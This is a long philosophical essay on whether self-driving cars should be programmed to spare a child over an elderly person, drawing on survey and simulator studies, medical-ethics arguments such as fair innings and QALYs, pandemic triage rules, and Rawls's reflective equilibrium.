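In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara studied how angry people get at different ways of programming cars. According to Paulo and colleagues' summary, participants felt moral outrage at cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, even when they did not favour that group. Cars that picked victims at random provoked less outrage. Anja Bodenschatz, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz similarly reported in 2021 that their participants preferred randomised outcomes, both in hypothetical cases and in decisions with real incentives.

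The Moral Machine team warned that the public would be furious when a car that ignores age kills a child. If De Freitas and Cikara are right, the public would also be furious to learn that a manufacturer had told its cars to aim for pensioners. When a car must hit either a child or a pensioner, "spare the child" and "aim for the pensioner" describe the same instruction, so a company that adopted it could expect people to approve of the first description and recoil from the second.

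However, someone can be outraged by a program that picks out the old and still think, on balance, that the alternatives are worse.

### What an impartial car would actually do

If a participant says that the car should treat the girl and the grandmother equally, the engineer still doesn't know which way the car should turn. Paulo and colleagues start from this problem. Their team includes Kirchmair, who criticised the commission's reliance on the airliner judgment.

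They propose to replace "equality" with impartiality, in a sense they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial with respect to some consideration if that consideration has no influence on it. An impartial car therefore lets no personal feature of the possible victims affect its decision. Because this requirement only excludes certain influences, it has to be combined with a decision rule that determines what the car does.

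A car could follow any of several impartial rules. It could choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving, always turn to the same side, or stay in its lane. Where the groups differ in size, it could save the larger one. Some of these rules still give people neither an equal outcome nor an equal chance. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside it, a car that stays on course gives her no chance and leaves him completely safe, even though it takes no account of her sex.

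The distinction fits Rule 9 closely, since its clause on personal features requires impartiality but gives no decision rule. The distinction also explains why some rules fail in a case like Lin's. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car about to hit a mother and her child. Swerving left would save one of them, swerving right would save the other, and staying on course would kill both. A car that picks at random among all three paths has a one in three chance of killing both. A rule to save as many lives as possible requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine which way. To avoid a pointless death without considering anyone's age, designers would need to combine two rules, so that the car first discards the path that kills both and then chooses at random between the other two.

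The team surveyed 102 people online in November 2023 to find out which rules people like. Each person answered nine questions about a car with faulty brakes. The dilemmas were between a child and an elderly person, a man and a woman, or a doctor and a homeless person. Each dilemma came in three versions that differed only in the third answer, which had the car choose at random, alternate, or take no action. The answers were worded bluntly. For example, one third answer had the car alternate between running over the doctor and running over the homeless person, and it mentioned the killing of each.

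Across all the questions, participants picked the impartial answer 68% of the time. Inaction was the most popular rule (76%), followed by random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). The paper suggests that inaction appeals to people because it doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone. That seems plausible, and it is compatible with the Moral Machine, where visitors gave almost no weight to staying on course. They could consider whether a victim was a child or a doctor, and a default appeals mainly to people who have already decided not to compare the victims.

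Most answers were impartial about gender (89.5%) and status (73.5%), but only 41.2% were impartial about age. The other 58.8% spared the child. Those last two percentages add up to 100%, so according to the published figures, nobody chose to spare the elderly person.

This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the forced choice created the age preference, because a majority of participants chose by age even though they had three ways to avoid it. But with only 102 participants, the margin of error on the age figure is about ten percentage points, so the wider population could be evenly split. It is safer to conclude that a large share of people want the child spared than that most do.

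### Behind a simulated wheel

In a questionnaire, people can easily describe themselves as fairer than they are. For *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018), Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues had 216 people drive in virtual reality at Osnabrück University in Germany. The car moved at a constant 36 km/h along a two-lane road in fog. A figure appeared in each lane, and the driver had four seconds to choose a lane. The software then took over the steering, and the screen went black five metres before the collision.

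The team analysed the choices of the 189 people who completed the experiment and coped with the training. About 90% of them spared a child over an adult, and about 90% spared a child over an elderly man. Between an adult and an elderly man, 72% spared the adult.

The drivers had no button for equal treatment, but they could be impartial by doing nothing, which was the most popular impartial rule in the survey by Paulo and colleagues. Because the software assigned the starting lane at random, a driver who always stayed in it would have hit the child half the time. Only about 10% hit the child, so at most about 20% could have been following this rule. By the same reasoning, up to 56% could have followed it when the choice was between the adult and the elderly man.

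Drivers may spare children partly because they are short, since small figures may arouse protective feelings at any age and a car is more likely to hit a low head. To test this, the experimenters added a man kneeling in the road, who was as tall as the child. When drivers had to choose between him and a standing adult, 62% spared him. When the choice was between the child and the kneeling man, 79% spared the child, compared with 90% when the adult was standing. Height or the risk of injury explains part of the effect, but not most of it.

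Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, report what appears to be the same experiment, with the same 189 people, so the two papers don't count as separate confirmations. Faulhaber and colleagues are more cautious about the drivers' reasons. Some participants said afterwards that the car had been too slow to kill anyone. If so, they may have hit the adult because an adult is more likely to survive, not because they valued the adult's life less. This explanation works less well for the elderly man, whom drivers hit more often than the adult even though he is more fragile.

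The same experiment put children on the road and adults on the pavement. Most drivers still spared the child, even though this meant driving onto the pavement and running down an adult. So they were willing to set aside Rule 9's protection of bystanders as well as its ban on considering age.

The sample represents the public poorly. The participants' average age was 24, two-thirds were men, and many were students. But they were in Germany, so defenders of Rule 9 can't easily dismiss the result as foreign. Bergmann and colleagues conclude that norms and intuitions diverge on age, although they suspect that people would be less comfortable with age distinctions in society at large than they were at the wheel.

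That suspicion points to the main limit of the simulator, which is that participants were drivers in an emergency and nobody asked them what a manufacturer should program into every car. Lütge's distinction between drivers and programmers therefore applies to them. The headset seems to matter less. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared virtual reality with text-based surveys, with and without time limits, and found that the method had no strong influence on moral decisions in traffic dilemmas.

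### How much depends on the wording

The available answers affect the results much more than the medium does. Three of the surveys asked people to choose between a young and an old victim but also offered a neutral answer, which was worded more concretely each time.

| Survey | Neutral answer | Chose it for age | Chose it for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat both groups equally | 77.3% | 97.9% |
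| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide who lives without considering personal features | 61.1% | 92.6% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Choose at random, alternate or take no action | 41.2% | 89.5% |

The samples differ, so some of the decline for age may come from who answered. But changing the wording doesn't always change answers much. The share of people who don't want cars to consider sex falls by only about eight points across the descriptions, compared with 36 for age. The most likely explanation is that many people are drawn both to equal treatment and to saving the child, and they endorse equal treatment until the question makes clear that it may kill the child.

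The questionnaires can't show which wording gets closer to what people want, because they record answers and not the reasons for them. The blunt wording has the advantage of describing what a car would do, whereas "treat equally" allows a participant to imagine that nobody dies, or that the car finds some fair solution the question doesn't mention. But a vivid description of a dying child may provoke a reaction that the same person would reject when thinking about a law for everyone.

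The data are also stronger evidence of a preference for children than of a preference for younger people in general. In the simulator, drivers spared the child just as often when the alternative was an adult as when it was an elderly man. If they had been counting the years each person had left, they should have spared the child more often when the alternative was the elderly man, though nine in ten already spared the child, which left little room for a difference to show. Bigman and Gray, like Paulo and colleagues, asked only about children and the elderly. There is much less evidence that people would favor a 30-year-old over a 50-year-old.

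The preference for sparing children has limits. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked participants to choose between a car's passengers and pedestrians. Adding a second passenger made people significantly more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but whether that passenger was a child made no significant difference. One passenger's age may have little effect when something else, such as who is inside the car, dominates the choice.

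Frank and colleagues also varied how long participants had to answer. In a choice between one pedestrian and one passenger, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian when they had about five seconds, and 36.5% did so when they had thirty. Answers to the question about age may be just as sensitive to time. Even thirty seconds is too short for a considered judgment. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered 13 dilemmas in one sitting, all of them scenarios in which the car identified children and predicted deaths without error.

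## Is sparing the young unjust discrimination?

A preference for sparing the young can be popular and still be unfair. Anyone who wants a car to consider age but ignore sex has to explain why the two should be treated differently. Most of the arguments come from medical ethics, where philosophers, economists and doctors have disagreed since the 1980s about who should get the last dialysis place or intensive care bed.

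### More years to lose

The simplest reason to spare Lin's girl is that she would lose more years than the grandmother. Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much well-being it produces, usually accept this reason because a child normally has more well-being ahead of her. Health economists turned the idea into a measure, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1, a year in poor health as less, and death as 0.

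In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), the British philosopher John Harris, a prominent critic of the measure, imagines seven people who will all die without treatment. George would gain seven years from it and the other six would gain one year each, but the hospital can treat only George or the six. Someone who maximises life-years treats George and lets six people die. Harris objects that this counts every year equally but gives no weight to the people who live them.

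The economist Alan Williams, one of the QALY's chief architects, thought that counting years treats people equally. In a reply printed with Harris's article, he wrote that a particular improvement in health should have equal value "no matter who gets it". On that view, a year of the grandmother's life counts as much as a year of the girl's, but the girl has more years left.

Harris (1985) had already admitted in *The Value of Life* that it is hard to ignore the length of a life altogether. Suppose one drug would give 120,000 cancer patients an extra month each, and another, at the same cost, would give 1,000 patients ten years each. Most people would choose the ten-year drug, but the total time gained doesn't explain their choice. Both drugs add 120,000 months, and the one-month drug would add more if it helped 121,000 people. Those who would still fund the ten-year drug must care about how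 much each person stands to lose, and not only about the total. The size of each person's loss is a better reason than the total for sparing the girl, because her loss is large even without anyone else's added to it.

### Losing everything you have

Harris's case for the grandmother starts from her wish to go on living. He argues that whoever dies loses the rest of their life, and nobody knows how long that would have been. If the grandmother wants to live as much as the girl does, they suffer the same injustice when somebody cuts their lives short.

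He imagines a fire in a lecture theatre from which rescuers can save only twenty students. If the students are between 17 and 55, it seems invidious for the rescuers to shout "youngest first!". He also imagines that he has cancer and about six months to live, and that rescuers pass him over after an accident because he has so little time left. The bad luck of having cancer would then have caused him a second piece of bad luck.

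In *The rationing debate*, Grimley Evans (1997), a professor of geriatric medicine at Oxford, defends old patients on related grounds. He argues that only the person living a life can put a value on it, and that nobody else is entitled to add lives together as if they were tonnes of coal.

But even if two people want equally to live, one may lose more by dying, just as one of two families who lose everything they own in a fire may lose far more than the other. The grandmother can compare dying at 80 with dying at eight for herself, so the comparison needn't depend on an outsider's opinion of her life. She is presumably glad that she didn't die at eight.

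### A fair innings

Harris also felt that the equal wish to live left something out. It seemed to him somewhat unfair for a person who has had a long and happy life to take the last place ahead of someone who hasn't. The fair innings argument, named after a batsman's turn in cricket, is meant to capture this unfairness. It assumes that a certain number of years is a reasonable share of life, and Harris sets the number at 70 for the sake of argument. Anyone who dies earlier has missed part of their share. Any years after 70 are a bonus, which others may take away if that is the only way to let someone else reach 70. Everyone under 70 has an equal claim, so a 30-year-old gets no preference over a 40-year-old.

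The 30-year-old can object that 40 seems like a fair innings to her. If that is a good argument, a 20-year-old can use it against her, and so on down, until the rule becomes "youngest first". Harris considers a reply that compares life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes, giving a runner four is no fairer than giving her three, since she won't finish either way. He thinks this reply only partly works, because people value each stage of life they complete as well as living a full lifespan.

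His solution is to leave the threshold vague. If no reasonable person would doubt that one patient is nearing old age and the other isn't, it is justifiable to save the younger one. Either patient would suffer the injustice of an early end to a life they want to continue, but only the younger one would also miss out on a fair innings. If reasonable people would disagree about whether the patients differ in this way, the choice has to be arbitrary.

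Harris's article on QALYs, published two years later, is harder to reconcile with this exception. In it, he rejects discrimination by life expectancy, which is compatible with the fair innings argument because that argument is about years already lived. But he also says that the only way to treat people as equals is to allocate scarce resources without preference, and a fair innings rule prefers some people to others.

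Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the feeling behind this idea of fairness that anyone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has been cheated, and anyone who lives past it is "living on borrowed time". He concludes that this kind of fairness requires more discrimination against the old than efficiency alone would.

Suppose the girl has a fatal illness and only a year to live. A car that maximised life-years would hit her, because the grandmother has ten years left. On the fair innings view, the car should still spare her, because she has lived only eight years. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) considers more generally whether to keep choosing the younger patient when the older one would benefit more. Most people who would spare a child probably wouldn't ask about her prognosis first. If so, they care more about how little life she has had than about how much she would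 gain.

Length is also a crude measure of how good a life has been. Williams accepts that quality matters too, but Grimley Evans objects that if a fair innings depends on happiness as well as years, society should give up on rich and fortunate people sooner than on deprived ones. Women would probably also have to get lower priority than men, because they live longer.

Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, draws on a related problem raised by Christine Overall to argue that fairness can't justify giving "old" patients low priority as a group. Old people's lives have varied too much for that, partly because of injustices of class, race, gender and disability. But Davies sees a possible case for giving children some priority, because anyone who dies in childhood is uncontroversially among the worst off.

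The case for giving priority to children is narrower than the fair innings argument and easier to defend. It also fits the surveys, which show a clearer preference for children than for younger people in general. A car that gave priority to children would favour the girl over a man of 40 too, so it wouldn't single out the grandmother.

### The girl, the grandmother and a student

A compromise would be to toss a coin unless the age difference is large. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, suggest that one might save a ten-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but toss a coin between a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old.

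This comparison of the rules uses round figures close to women's life expectancy in western Europe: 75 more years at age eight, 63 at 20, 25 at 60 and ten at 80. The car must hit one of two people, and everything except their ages is equal.

| Rule | 8 or 80 | 8 or 20 | 8 or 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lives | Toss a coin | Toss a coin | Toss a coin |
| Most life-years | Spare the child | Spare the child | Spare the child |
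| Fair innings of 70 | Spare the child | Toss a coin | Toss a coin |
| Coin toss unless the gap is large | Spare the child | Toss a coin | Spare the child |

Only the equal-lives rule would choose between the girl and the grandmother by chance. A coin toss would lose 42.5 years of life on average, while always sparing the girl would lose ten. Between the girl and a student of 20, a coin toss would lose 69 years on average, and always sparing the girl would lose 63. The coin toss therefore loses 32.5 more years in the first case but only six more in the second, which is a decent reason to treat the cases differently.

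The fair innings rule and the compromise treat the 60-year-old differently. A strict threshold of 70 gives her the same claim as a child of eight, because neither has reached it. Harris's vaguer version might avoid this odd result, since he suggests that preferring a 30-year-old to someone of 65 may not be invidious.

Counting life-years is harder to defend when the groups are larger. Seven grandmothers with ten years each have 70 years left between them, and the girl has 75, so a car that maximised life-years would kill all seven to save her. Harris objects in the same way to sacrificing two 45-year-olds for one 15-year-old. The fair innings argument doesn't clearly avoid this problem, because if years after 70 are only a bonus, it needs a further principle to limit how many grandmothers may die for one girl.

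The compromise does not specify how large an age gap must be to count as large. Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, describes a method that could help. He would offer people a choice between giving everyone two extra years of life and giving four extra years to the half of the population that dies younger. He would then gradually reduce the years offered in the second option until people switched to the first. A researcher could similarly shrink the age gap between two victims until people preferred to toss a coin. This would show where people draw the line, but not whether that line is fair.

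### Everyone old was once young

A car that spared the young would favour everyone for part of their lives, while one that spared men would always favour the same people. This is the main reason for thinking that age differs from sex or race, and the American philosopher Norman Daniels built a theory of health care on it.

Daniels thinks that rationing by age can be prudent, and therefore permissible, in some conditions of scarcity (Brauer, 2008, *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health*). A person planning her whole life might accept less protection in old age in return for more in childhood. If she had to face one deadly risk, she would lose about 75 years of life if it killed her at eight, but only ten if it killed her at 80.

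Daniels distinguishes fairness between age groups from fairness between birth cohorts. People may get different treatment at different stages of life, but people born in different years should get roughly similar returns over their lives. Programming self-driving cars to spare the young makes the second kind of fairness difficult to achieve. A woman who is 80 in 2026 was eight in 1954, when no software existed to spare her. She would face the added risk in old age without having been protected as a child, whereas today's eight-year-old would be protected now and face the risk later.

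Supporters could answer that human drivers probably swerved for children in 1954 too, and that the unfairness will fade as people grow up with the technology. Both points have some force, but neither does much to justify the policy to today's grandmother if she never agreed to the exchange.

Equal treatment over a whole life isn't always enough to make a rule just. A law that took the vote away from everyone at 70 would treat all lives alike, but it would still be deeply unjust, because it would make old people subordinate to their fellow citizens for the rest of their lives. Daniels's argument shows that sparing the young needn't be the same wrong as sparing men, though it could still be wrong in some other way.

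### Insult and disability

One reason sparing the young might be unjust is that it insults the old. Grimley Evans warns against creating a class of people, defined by something they can't control, whose lives the state considers not worth the money. An old woman who knew that every car on the street would turn towards her to avoid a child might reasonably feel that she belonged to such a class.

The fair innings argument implies that the older woman has already had years of life that the girl hasn't, not that her life is worth less. But people may still find it insulting, even after thinking about it. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, a study in which members of the public deliberated about intensive care, participants firmly rejected the fair innings principle throughout. They found it arbitrary and unfair, and some pointed out how much older people still contribute.

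Followers of Kant would object that treating a person merely as a means violates their dignity. That charge is difficult to press in Lin's case, because the car doesn't use the grandmother to save the girl, who would survive just as well if the grandmother weren't there. Kantians must instead object to the program's ranking the two people's claims to life at all. Defenders of a fair innings can reply that the program compares how many years each person has had, not how much each is worth, but a Kantian may well answer that a person's claim to life doesn't weaken the longer they live.

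Disability is a more serious problem for anyone who counts life-years. Harris imagines an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia, competing for treatment with someone who would have about five years of perfect health. If life with paraplegia is scored low enough, the other patient gets the treatment, even though both want to live just as much. Harris calls this double jeopardy, because the first misfortune becomes the reason for a second. Counting life-years without adjusting for quality avoids ranking people by disability as such, but it still disadvantages anyone whose condition shortens life.

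Some philosophers accept the implication. In *Disability, discrimination and death*, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2014) argue that predicted disability is directly relevant when hospitals ration life-saving treatment for newborns. Someone who wants cars to spare the young but finds that conclusion repugnant has a good reason to rely on years lived instead, because a disabled 20-year-old hasn't had a fair innings, whatever her prognosis.

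### Choosing without knowing your age

Contractualists hold that rules are fair if people would agree to them under fair conditions. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Savulescu and colleagues think people behind the veil would plausibly spare the younger person. Utilitarians would also spare the younger person, but the Kantian view, as the German commission applied it, rules out choosing by age.

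Psychologists tested the idea in two online experiments during the pandemic, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Participants read about a doctor with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived first, and a 25-year-old came in moments later. Whichever patient got the ventilator would live to 80. Before judging the case, some participants had to imagine that they were equally likely to be either patient and say what they would want for themselves.

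In the first experiment, with 414 participants, 66% of those who had done the exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of the others. In the second, with 1,256 participants, the figures were 61% and 53%. In each experiment, about three-quarters of those imagining themselves behind the veil wanted the younger patient to have the ventilator.

The exercise had its largest effect on older people. In the second experiment, 62% of participants aged 60 or over favoured the younger patient after the exercise, compared with 33% without it. Only 110 people were in that age group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference suggests that self-interest explains part of the resistance to age rules.

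The result is less surprising given the set-up. If the doctor saves the older patient, the two patients die at 25 and 80, and if the doctor saves the younger one, they die at 65 and 80. The chance of dying that day is one in two either way, so anyone who only wants a long life should choose to save the younger patient. Much the same holds for the girl and the grandmother. With the life expectancies above, sparing the girl means deaths at 80 and 83, and sparing the grandmother means deaths at eight and 90.

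*The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (2016) provides evidence for tossing a coin when the gap is small. Arora, Savulescu and colleagues asked 109 people, mostly Americans, which of two newborns should get the only intensive-care bed. Respondents could choose either baby or a coin toss. Most chose the baby with the better prognosis in every comparison except when one baby would live for 40 years and the other for 41. In that case, two-thirds wanted a coin toss.

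Savulescu and colleagues base their compromise on this finding, but it is weak evidence for choices between children and adults. Arora and colleagues used newborns to exclude age as a factor, and a gap of one year in 41 is much smaller than the gap between a child of ten and a 20-year-old. Respondents also did not make that choice behind a veil. Arora and colleagues used the veil only for questions about disability and the chance of survival, where it made no significant difference. When the choice was between a moderately and a severely disabled baby, 80% chose the less disabled one without the veil and 77% with it.

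That last result shows why the veil can't settle what is just. Choosers behind it don't know their own age, so it can show that a preference for the young isn't merely the young looking after themselves. But those choosers will favour any group that has more to gain. Women live longer than men, so a chooser who wanted the longest expected life would have cars spare a woman rather than a man of the same age. Savulescu and colleagues avoid this by treating men's and women's futures as broadly equal, but that works only if small differences don't count, and a large difference caused by illness or disability would still count.

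A choice behind the veil of ignorance isn't consent, either. The real grandmother knows her age and can refuse a bargain that an imaginary version of her would have accepted.

### From ventilators to cars

During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors had to plan for this sort of choice, and national guidelines differed. According to *Systemising triage*, which compares them, the intensive-care society of Australia and New Zealand gave priority to patients who had lived through fewer stages of life when their clinical claims were similar. Spain's health ministry rejected the fair innings criterion as a violation of equal human dignity.

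Germany's 2022 triage law adopted the Spanish position on age. Schuster recounts that parliament acted after the Constitutional Court ruled in December 2021 on the protection of disabled patients. The court's 2025 ruling against the law concerned federal powers, so the law shows parliament's view of age but not the court's.

Even a settled answer about ventilators wouldn't transfer directly to cars. Schuster describes a hospital with two free ventilators and five patients who need one. The three who go without die of their disease. He thinks criminal law lets the doctor choose who gets a ventilator, even by long-term life expectancy. But in his view the doctor may not disconnect an 83-year-old who is already on a ventilator to save a 35-year-old father, because the old man has a secure position that another person's need doesn't cancel.

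Lin's case resembles the case of the free ventilators. Both pedestrians will die if the car goes straight, so turning either way saves one of them. If the girl has a stronger claim to rescue, that is a reason to save her.

The case is different if the grandmother is on the pavement and only the girl is in the car's path. The grandmother is in no danger until the car turns towards her, so steering into her is much more like disconnecting the 83-year-old. Harris limits the fair innings argument to forced choices between lives and says it is still wrong to end the life of someone who wants to live. Schuster's point that nobody is yet in a safe position when the car is programmed holds for a program that ignores age. But a program that spares the young would make the grandmother less safe on the pavement than a child from the day the car was sold, and having had a fair innings doesn't seem a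 good enough reason to put her at that disadvantage.

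## When can a judgment about one case defeat a principle?

Harris thought it invidious for rescuers at a fire to shout "youngest first!", so he adjusted the fair innings argument to avoid endorsing that. He could instead have kept the simpler argument and concluded that his reaction was mistaken. Anyone who thinks a car should obviously spare Lin's girl, despite Rule 9, has the same choice between changing a principle and giving up a judgment about one case. Rawls gave the most influential account of how to choose.

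Rawls's goal is reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and considered judgments agree after the person has adjusted each to fit the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, seeking this state is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers use the method far more often than they name it. A philosopher who proposes a principle, tests it on an example and then revises it is probably using this method.

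### Which judgments count

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls began by describing a competent judge, who needs only normal intelligence but must know the facts of the case, keep an open mind, watch for their own prejudices and be able to imagine each competing interest as if it were their own. Rawls left the judge's principles out of this description because he wanted to support principles by showing that they fit competent judges' verdicts. That fit would prove nothing if he had picked the judges for holding those principles.

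Even a competent judge's verdict has to pass seven tests. The judge must not suffer for giving it or stand to gain from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. The judge must have examined the facts carefully, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain, and other competent judges must have decided similar cases the same way. Finally, the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because a principle trivially fits any verdict derived from it.

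By these standards, almost no judgment anyone has made about Lin's case can defeat a principle. The case is imaginary and deliberately difficult, and no survey gave old people a chance to argue back. Lütge's verdict doesn't qualify either, because he derived it from the principle of human dignity.

Rawls later relaxed the tests. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the revised edition of his 1971 book, he sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, but he no longer excludes imaginary cases. Designers need to use judgments about imaginary cases because they have to decide before any crash has happened. But Rawls's original worry still applies, since people have had little opportunity to reflect on cases so far from their experience.

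Even the shorter list may exclude too much. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, raises the possibility that moral outrage is a better guide to serious wrongs than calm is. If so, people's anger at cars programmed to hit pensioners rather than younger people is evidence that programming them this way is wrong, and filtering it out would be a mistake.

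### Testing a principle

Rawls then looks for principles that would lead anyone who applied them consistently to the same judgments in each case. He compares this to grammar. Native speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from a bad one, but the rules needed to reproduce their judgments go far beyond any they could recite. Similarly, "treat everyone equally" may be only a rough version of the principles behind people's sense of justice.

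Rawls's 1951 article sets four tests for a principle, and fitting the verdicts is only one of them. Competent judges should also come to accept the principle freely after open discussion, and it should help them settle disputes that were troubling them. The last test is whether they keep the principle when some of their judgments contradict it. For example, people often blame others for traits they couldn't have changed, but when reminded that nobody deserves condemnation for such traits, many withdraw the blame and keep the principle. Rawls would like an explanation for the discarded judgment, such as a factual mistake or a narrow bias, but he doesn't require one.

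When visitors to the Moral Machine used sliders to state a general policy, they dropped their preference for sparing executives but kept their preference for sparing the young. By this last test, the ban on ranking people by personal features defeats the intuition about social status but not the one about age. This suggests that people don't see the two distinctions as alike, though they could be wrong about that.

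The 1951 article also proposes a principle for goods that people can't share. The strength of a claim depends on the needs and wants that the good would satisfy, and when equal claims compete, an "impartially arbitrary" method, such as drawing the highest card, should decide. If the girl and the grandmother have equal claims to survive, the car should choose at random. But people who want to spare the girl usually deny that the claims are equal, and the principle doesn't resolve that disagreement.

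### Which side gives way

By 1971 Rawls was describing the method as repeatedly adjusting principles and convictions until they agree. People start with some convictions they hold firmly, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, and treat them as "provisional fixed points" that any principle must fit. When a principle conflicts with a conviction, they can revise either one, even if the conviction is a fixed point.

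He gives no formula for deciding which to revise. The Harvard handout lists three options: choose arbitrarily, make the change that seems most plausible, or make the change that really is most plausible. An arbitrary choice would justify nothing, and we can only judge what really is most plausible by what seems so. The encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the second option, in which a person favours no type of belief in advance and decides by what seems most likely to be true after thorough reflection.

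That leaves a lot to the individual, but a judgment about a single case is clearly stronger if the person is surer of the verdict than of the principle's application to that case, and if nobody can find a mistake behind the verdict. It also helps to have a replacement for the principle. Rawls warns that a counterexample may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, which is presumably true of every theory. The important question is which available theory is the best approximation overall. Someone who cites the girl against Rule 9 therefore has a much stronger case if they can offer another rule that spares her and still forbids cars to choose by sex, race or disability.

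### Background theories

A person could bring their principles and judgments into agreement without learning much. Someone who grew up despising old people might find a principle that fits this contempt, fix a few inconsistencies and stop there. Rawls calls this narrow reflective equilibrium. To reach wide equilibrium, the person must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, which may change their views completely. Rawls admits that nobody can examine every rival, so he compares his own theory with only a few traditional ones.

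Norman Daniels, whose theory of prudent rationing would allow some priority for the young, developed the wide version of reflective equilibrium in a 1979 essay. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1996), a reprint of that essay, he points out that moral judgments may only reflect class, culture, self-interest or historical accident, and that matching them to principles won't reveal this. He therefore adds background theories, for example about what a person is, what role morality plays in society or how human psychology works. In wide equilibrium, judgments, principles and background theories all have to agree.

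He also requires the background theories to have some independent support. Suppose someone defends sparing the girl by appealing to the fair innings argument, but accepts that argument only because it spares the girl. They have counted one judgment twice. If they also accept the argument because of a theory about how a prudent person would plan a whole life, the argument gives their judgment some extra support.

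### The case against trusting intuitions

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks this method gives moral intuitions too much weight from the start. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he rejects the comparison with science used to support it. Scientists try to explain their observations, so they can't discard an inconvenient one without explaining the error. A moral theory is meant to tell people what they ought to do, and it could contradict every common intuition and still be the best one. Singer notes that many people's views on suicide and euthanasia come from centuries of Christian dominance, even if those people are no longer Christian.

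He draws on experiments in which the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of people considering versions of the trolley problem. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people judged "personal" harms, such as pushing a man off a bridge, than when they judged impersonal ones, such as throwing a switch. The minority who approved of pushing the man took longer to answer, apparently because they had to overcome an initial reaction.

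Singer's explanation is evolutionary. For most of human history, people could harm each other only at close range, so they evolved a strong aversion to shoving someone to his death and no particular aversion to throwing switches. But it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. Singer concludes that the two cases very probably have no morally relevant difference, and that philosophers should stop looking for a principle to justify treating them differently.

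People's explanations of their own judgments are also unreliable. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene recounts an experiment in which people chose between several pairs of tights and explained their choice by the knit or the sheerness. The pairs were identical, and people tended to prefer those on the right. Someone who spares the girl and gives her seventy remaining years as the reason may likewise have made up that reason after deciding.

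In a 2013 talk, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene compares gut reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning to its manual mode. He infers that people should rely more on reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. Dale (2020) sets out and criticises this argument in *Neurons and normativity*. If Greene is right, designers of self-driving cars should rely more on reasoning, because instructing a whole fleet of vehicles on whom to hit is a problem that earlier generations never faced.

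Another worry is that irrelevant factors can affect moral judgments. Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which people's moods and the framing of the question influenced their answers to trolley dilemmas. If someone's verdict changes while the facts of the case stay the same, at least one verdict is wrong.

### Replies to the debunkers

The philosopher Selim Berker doubts that brain scans add anything to Singer's argument. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), he argues that such arguments either rely on a bad inference or depend on moral intuitions of their own. A scan can show that a judgment came from an emotional process, but to show that the judgment is unreliable, we must also claim that the process responds to something morally irrelevant. Singer makes this claim when he says that it doesn't matter how long a method of killing has existed. But that is itself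 a moral intuition, and anyone who shares it can dismiss the difference between the bridge and the switch without a brain scan. Singer partly agrees, since he says that Greene's data alone can't prove any moral view right or wrong.

Philosophers who claim to do without intuitions tend to rely on them anyway. Singer thinks it is rational to regard five deaths as worse than one. To the objection that this too is an intuition, he answers that it may be a "rational intuition" with no evolutionary origin, though he admits that it isn't easy to say what makes a moral judgment rational in this sense. Harman (2015) points out in *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* that Singer's argument for giving much more to famine relief also starts from a verdict about a case, that a man who walks past a drowning child ought to save it even if he muddies his suit.

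Leaving the matter to experts doesn't avoid the problem either. Savulescu and colleagues argue that policymakers who ignore the public's intuitions and follow ethical theory will be relying on the intuitions of a handful of philosophers, whose backgrounds may be highly unusual. A 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

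A debunking argument must show that a particular judgment comes from something irrelevant, without discrediting every other judgment as well. Evolution can explain the wish to save the girl, because animals that protect their young leave more descendants. But the same explanation covers parents' belief that they should feed their babies, which nobody rejects on those grounds.

Defenders of Rule 9 also have reason to be wary of Greene's research, because his argument, if it worked, would probably undermine Rule 9 before it undermined the case for sparing the girl. He associates emotion with judgments that forbid harming someone for the greater good, and reasoning with judgments that are easy to justify by their consequences. Sparing the person with seventy years left is easy to justify by its consequences. A ban on comparing people, which rests on dignity, looks much more like the kind of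 judgment Greene distrusts.

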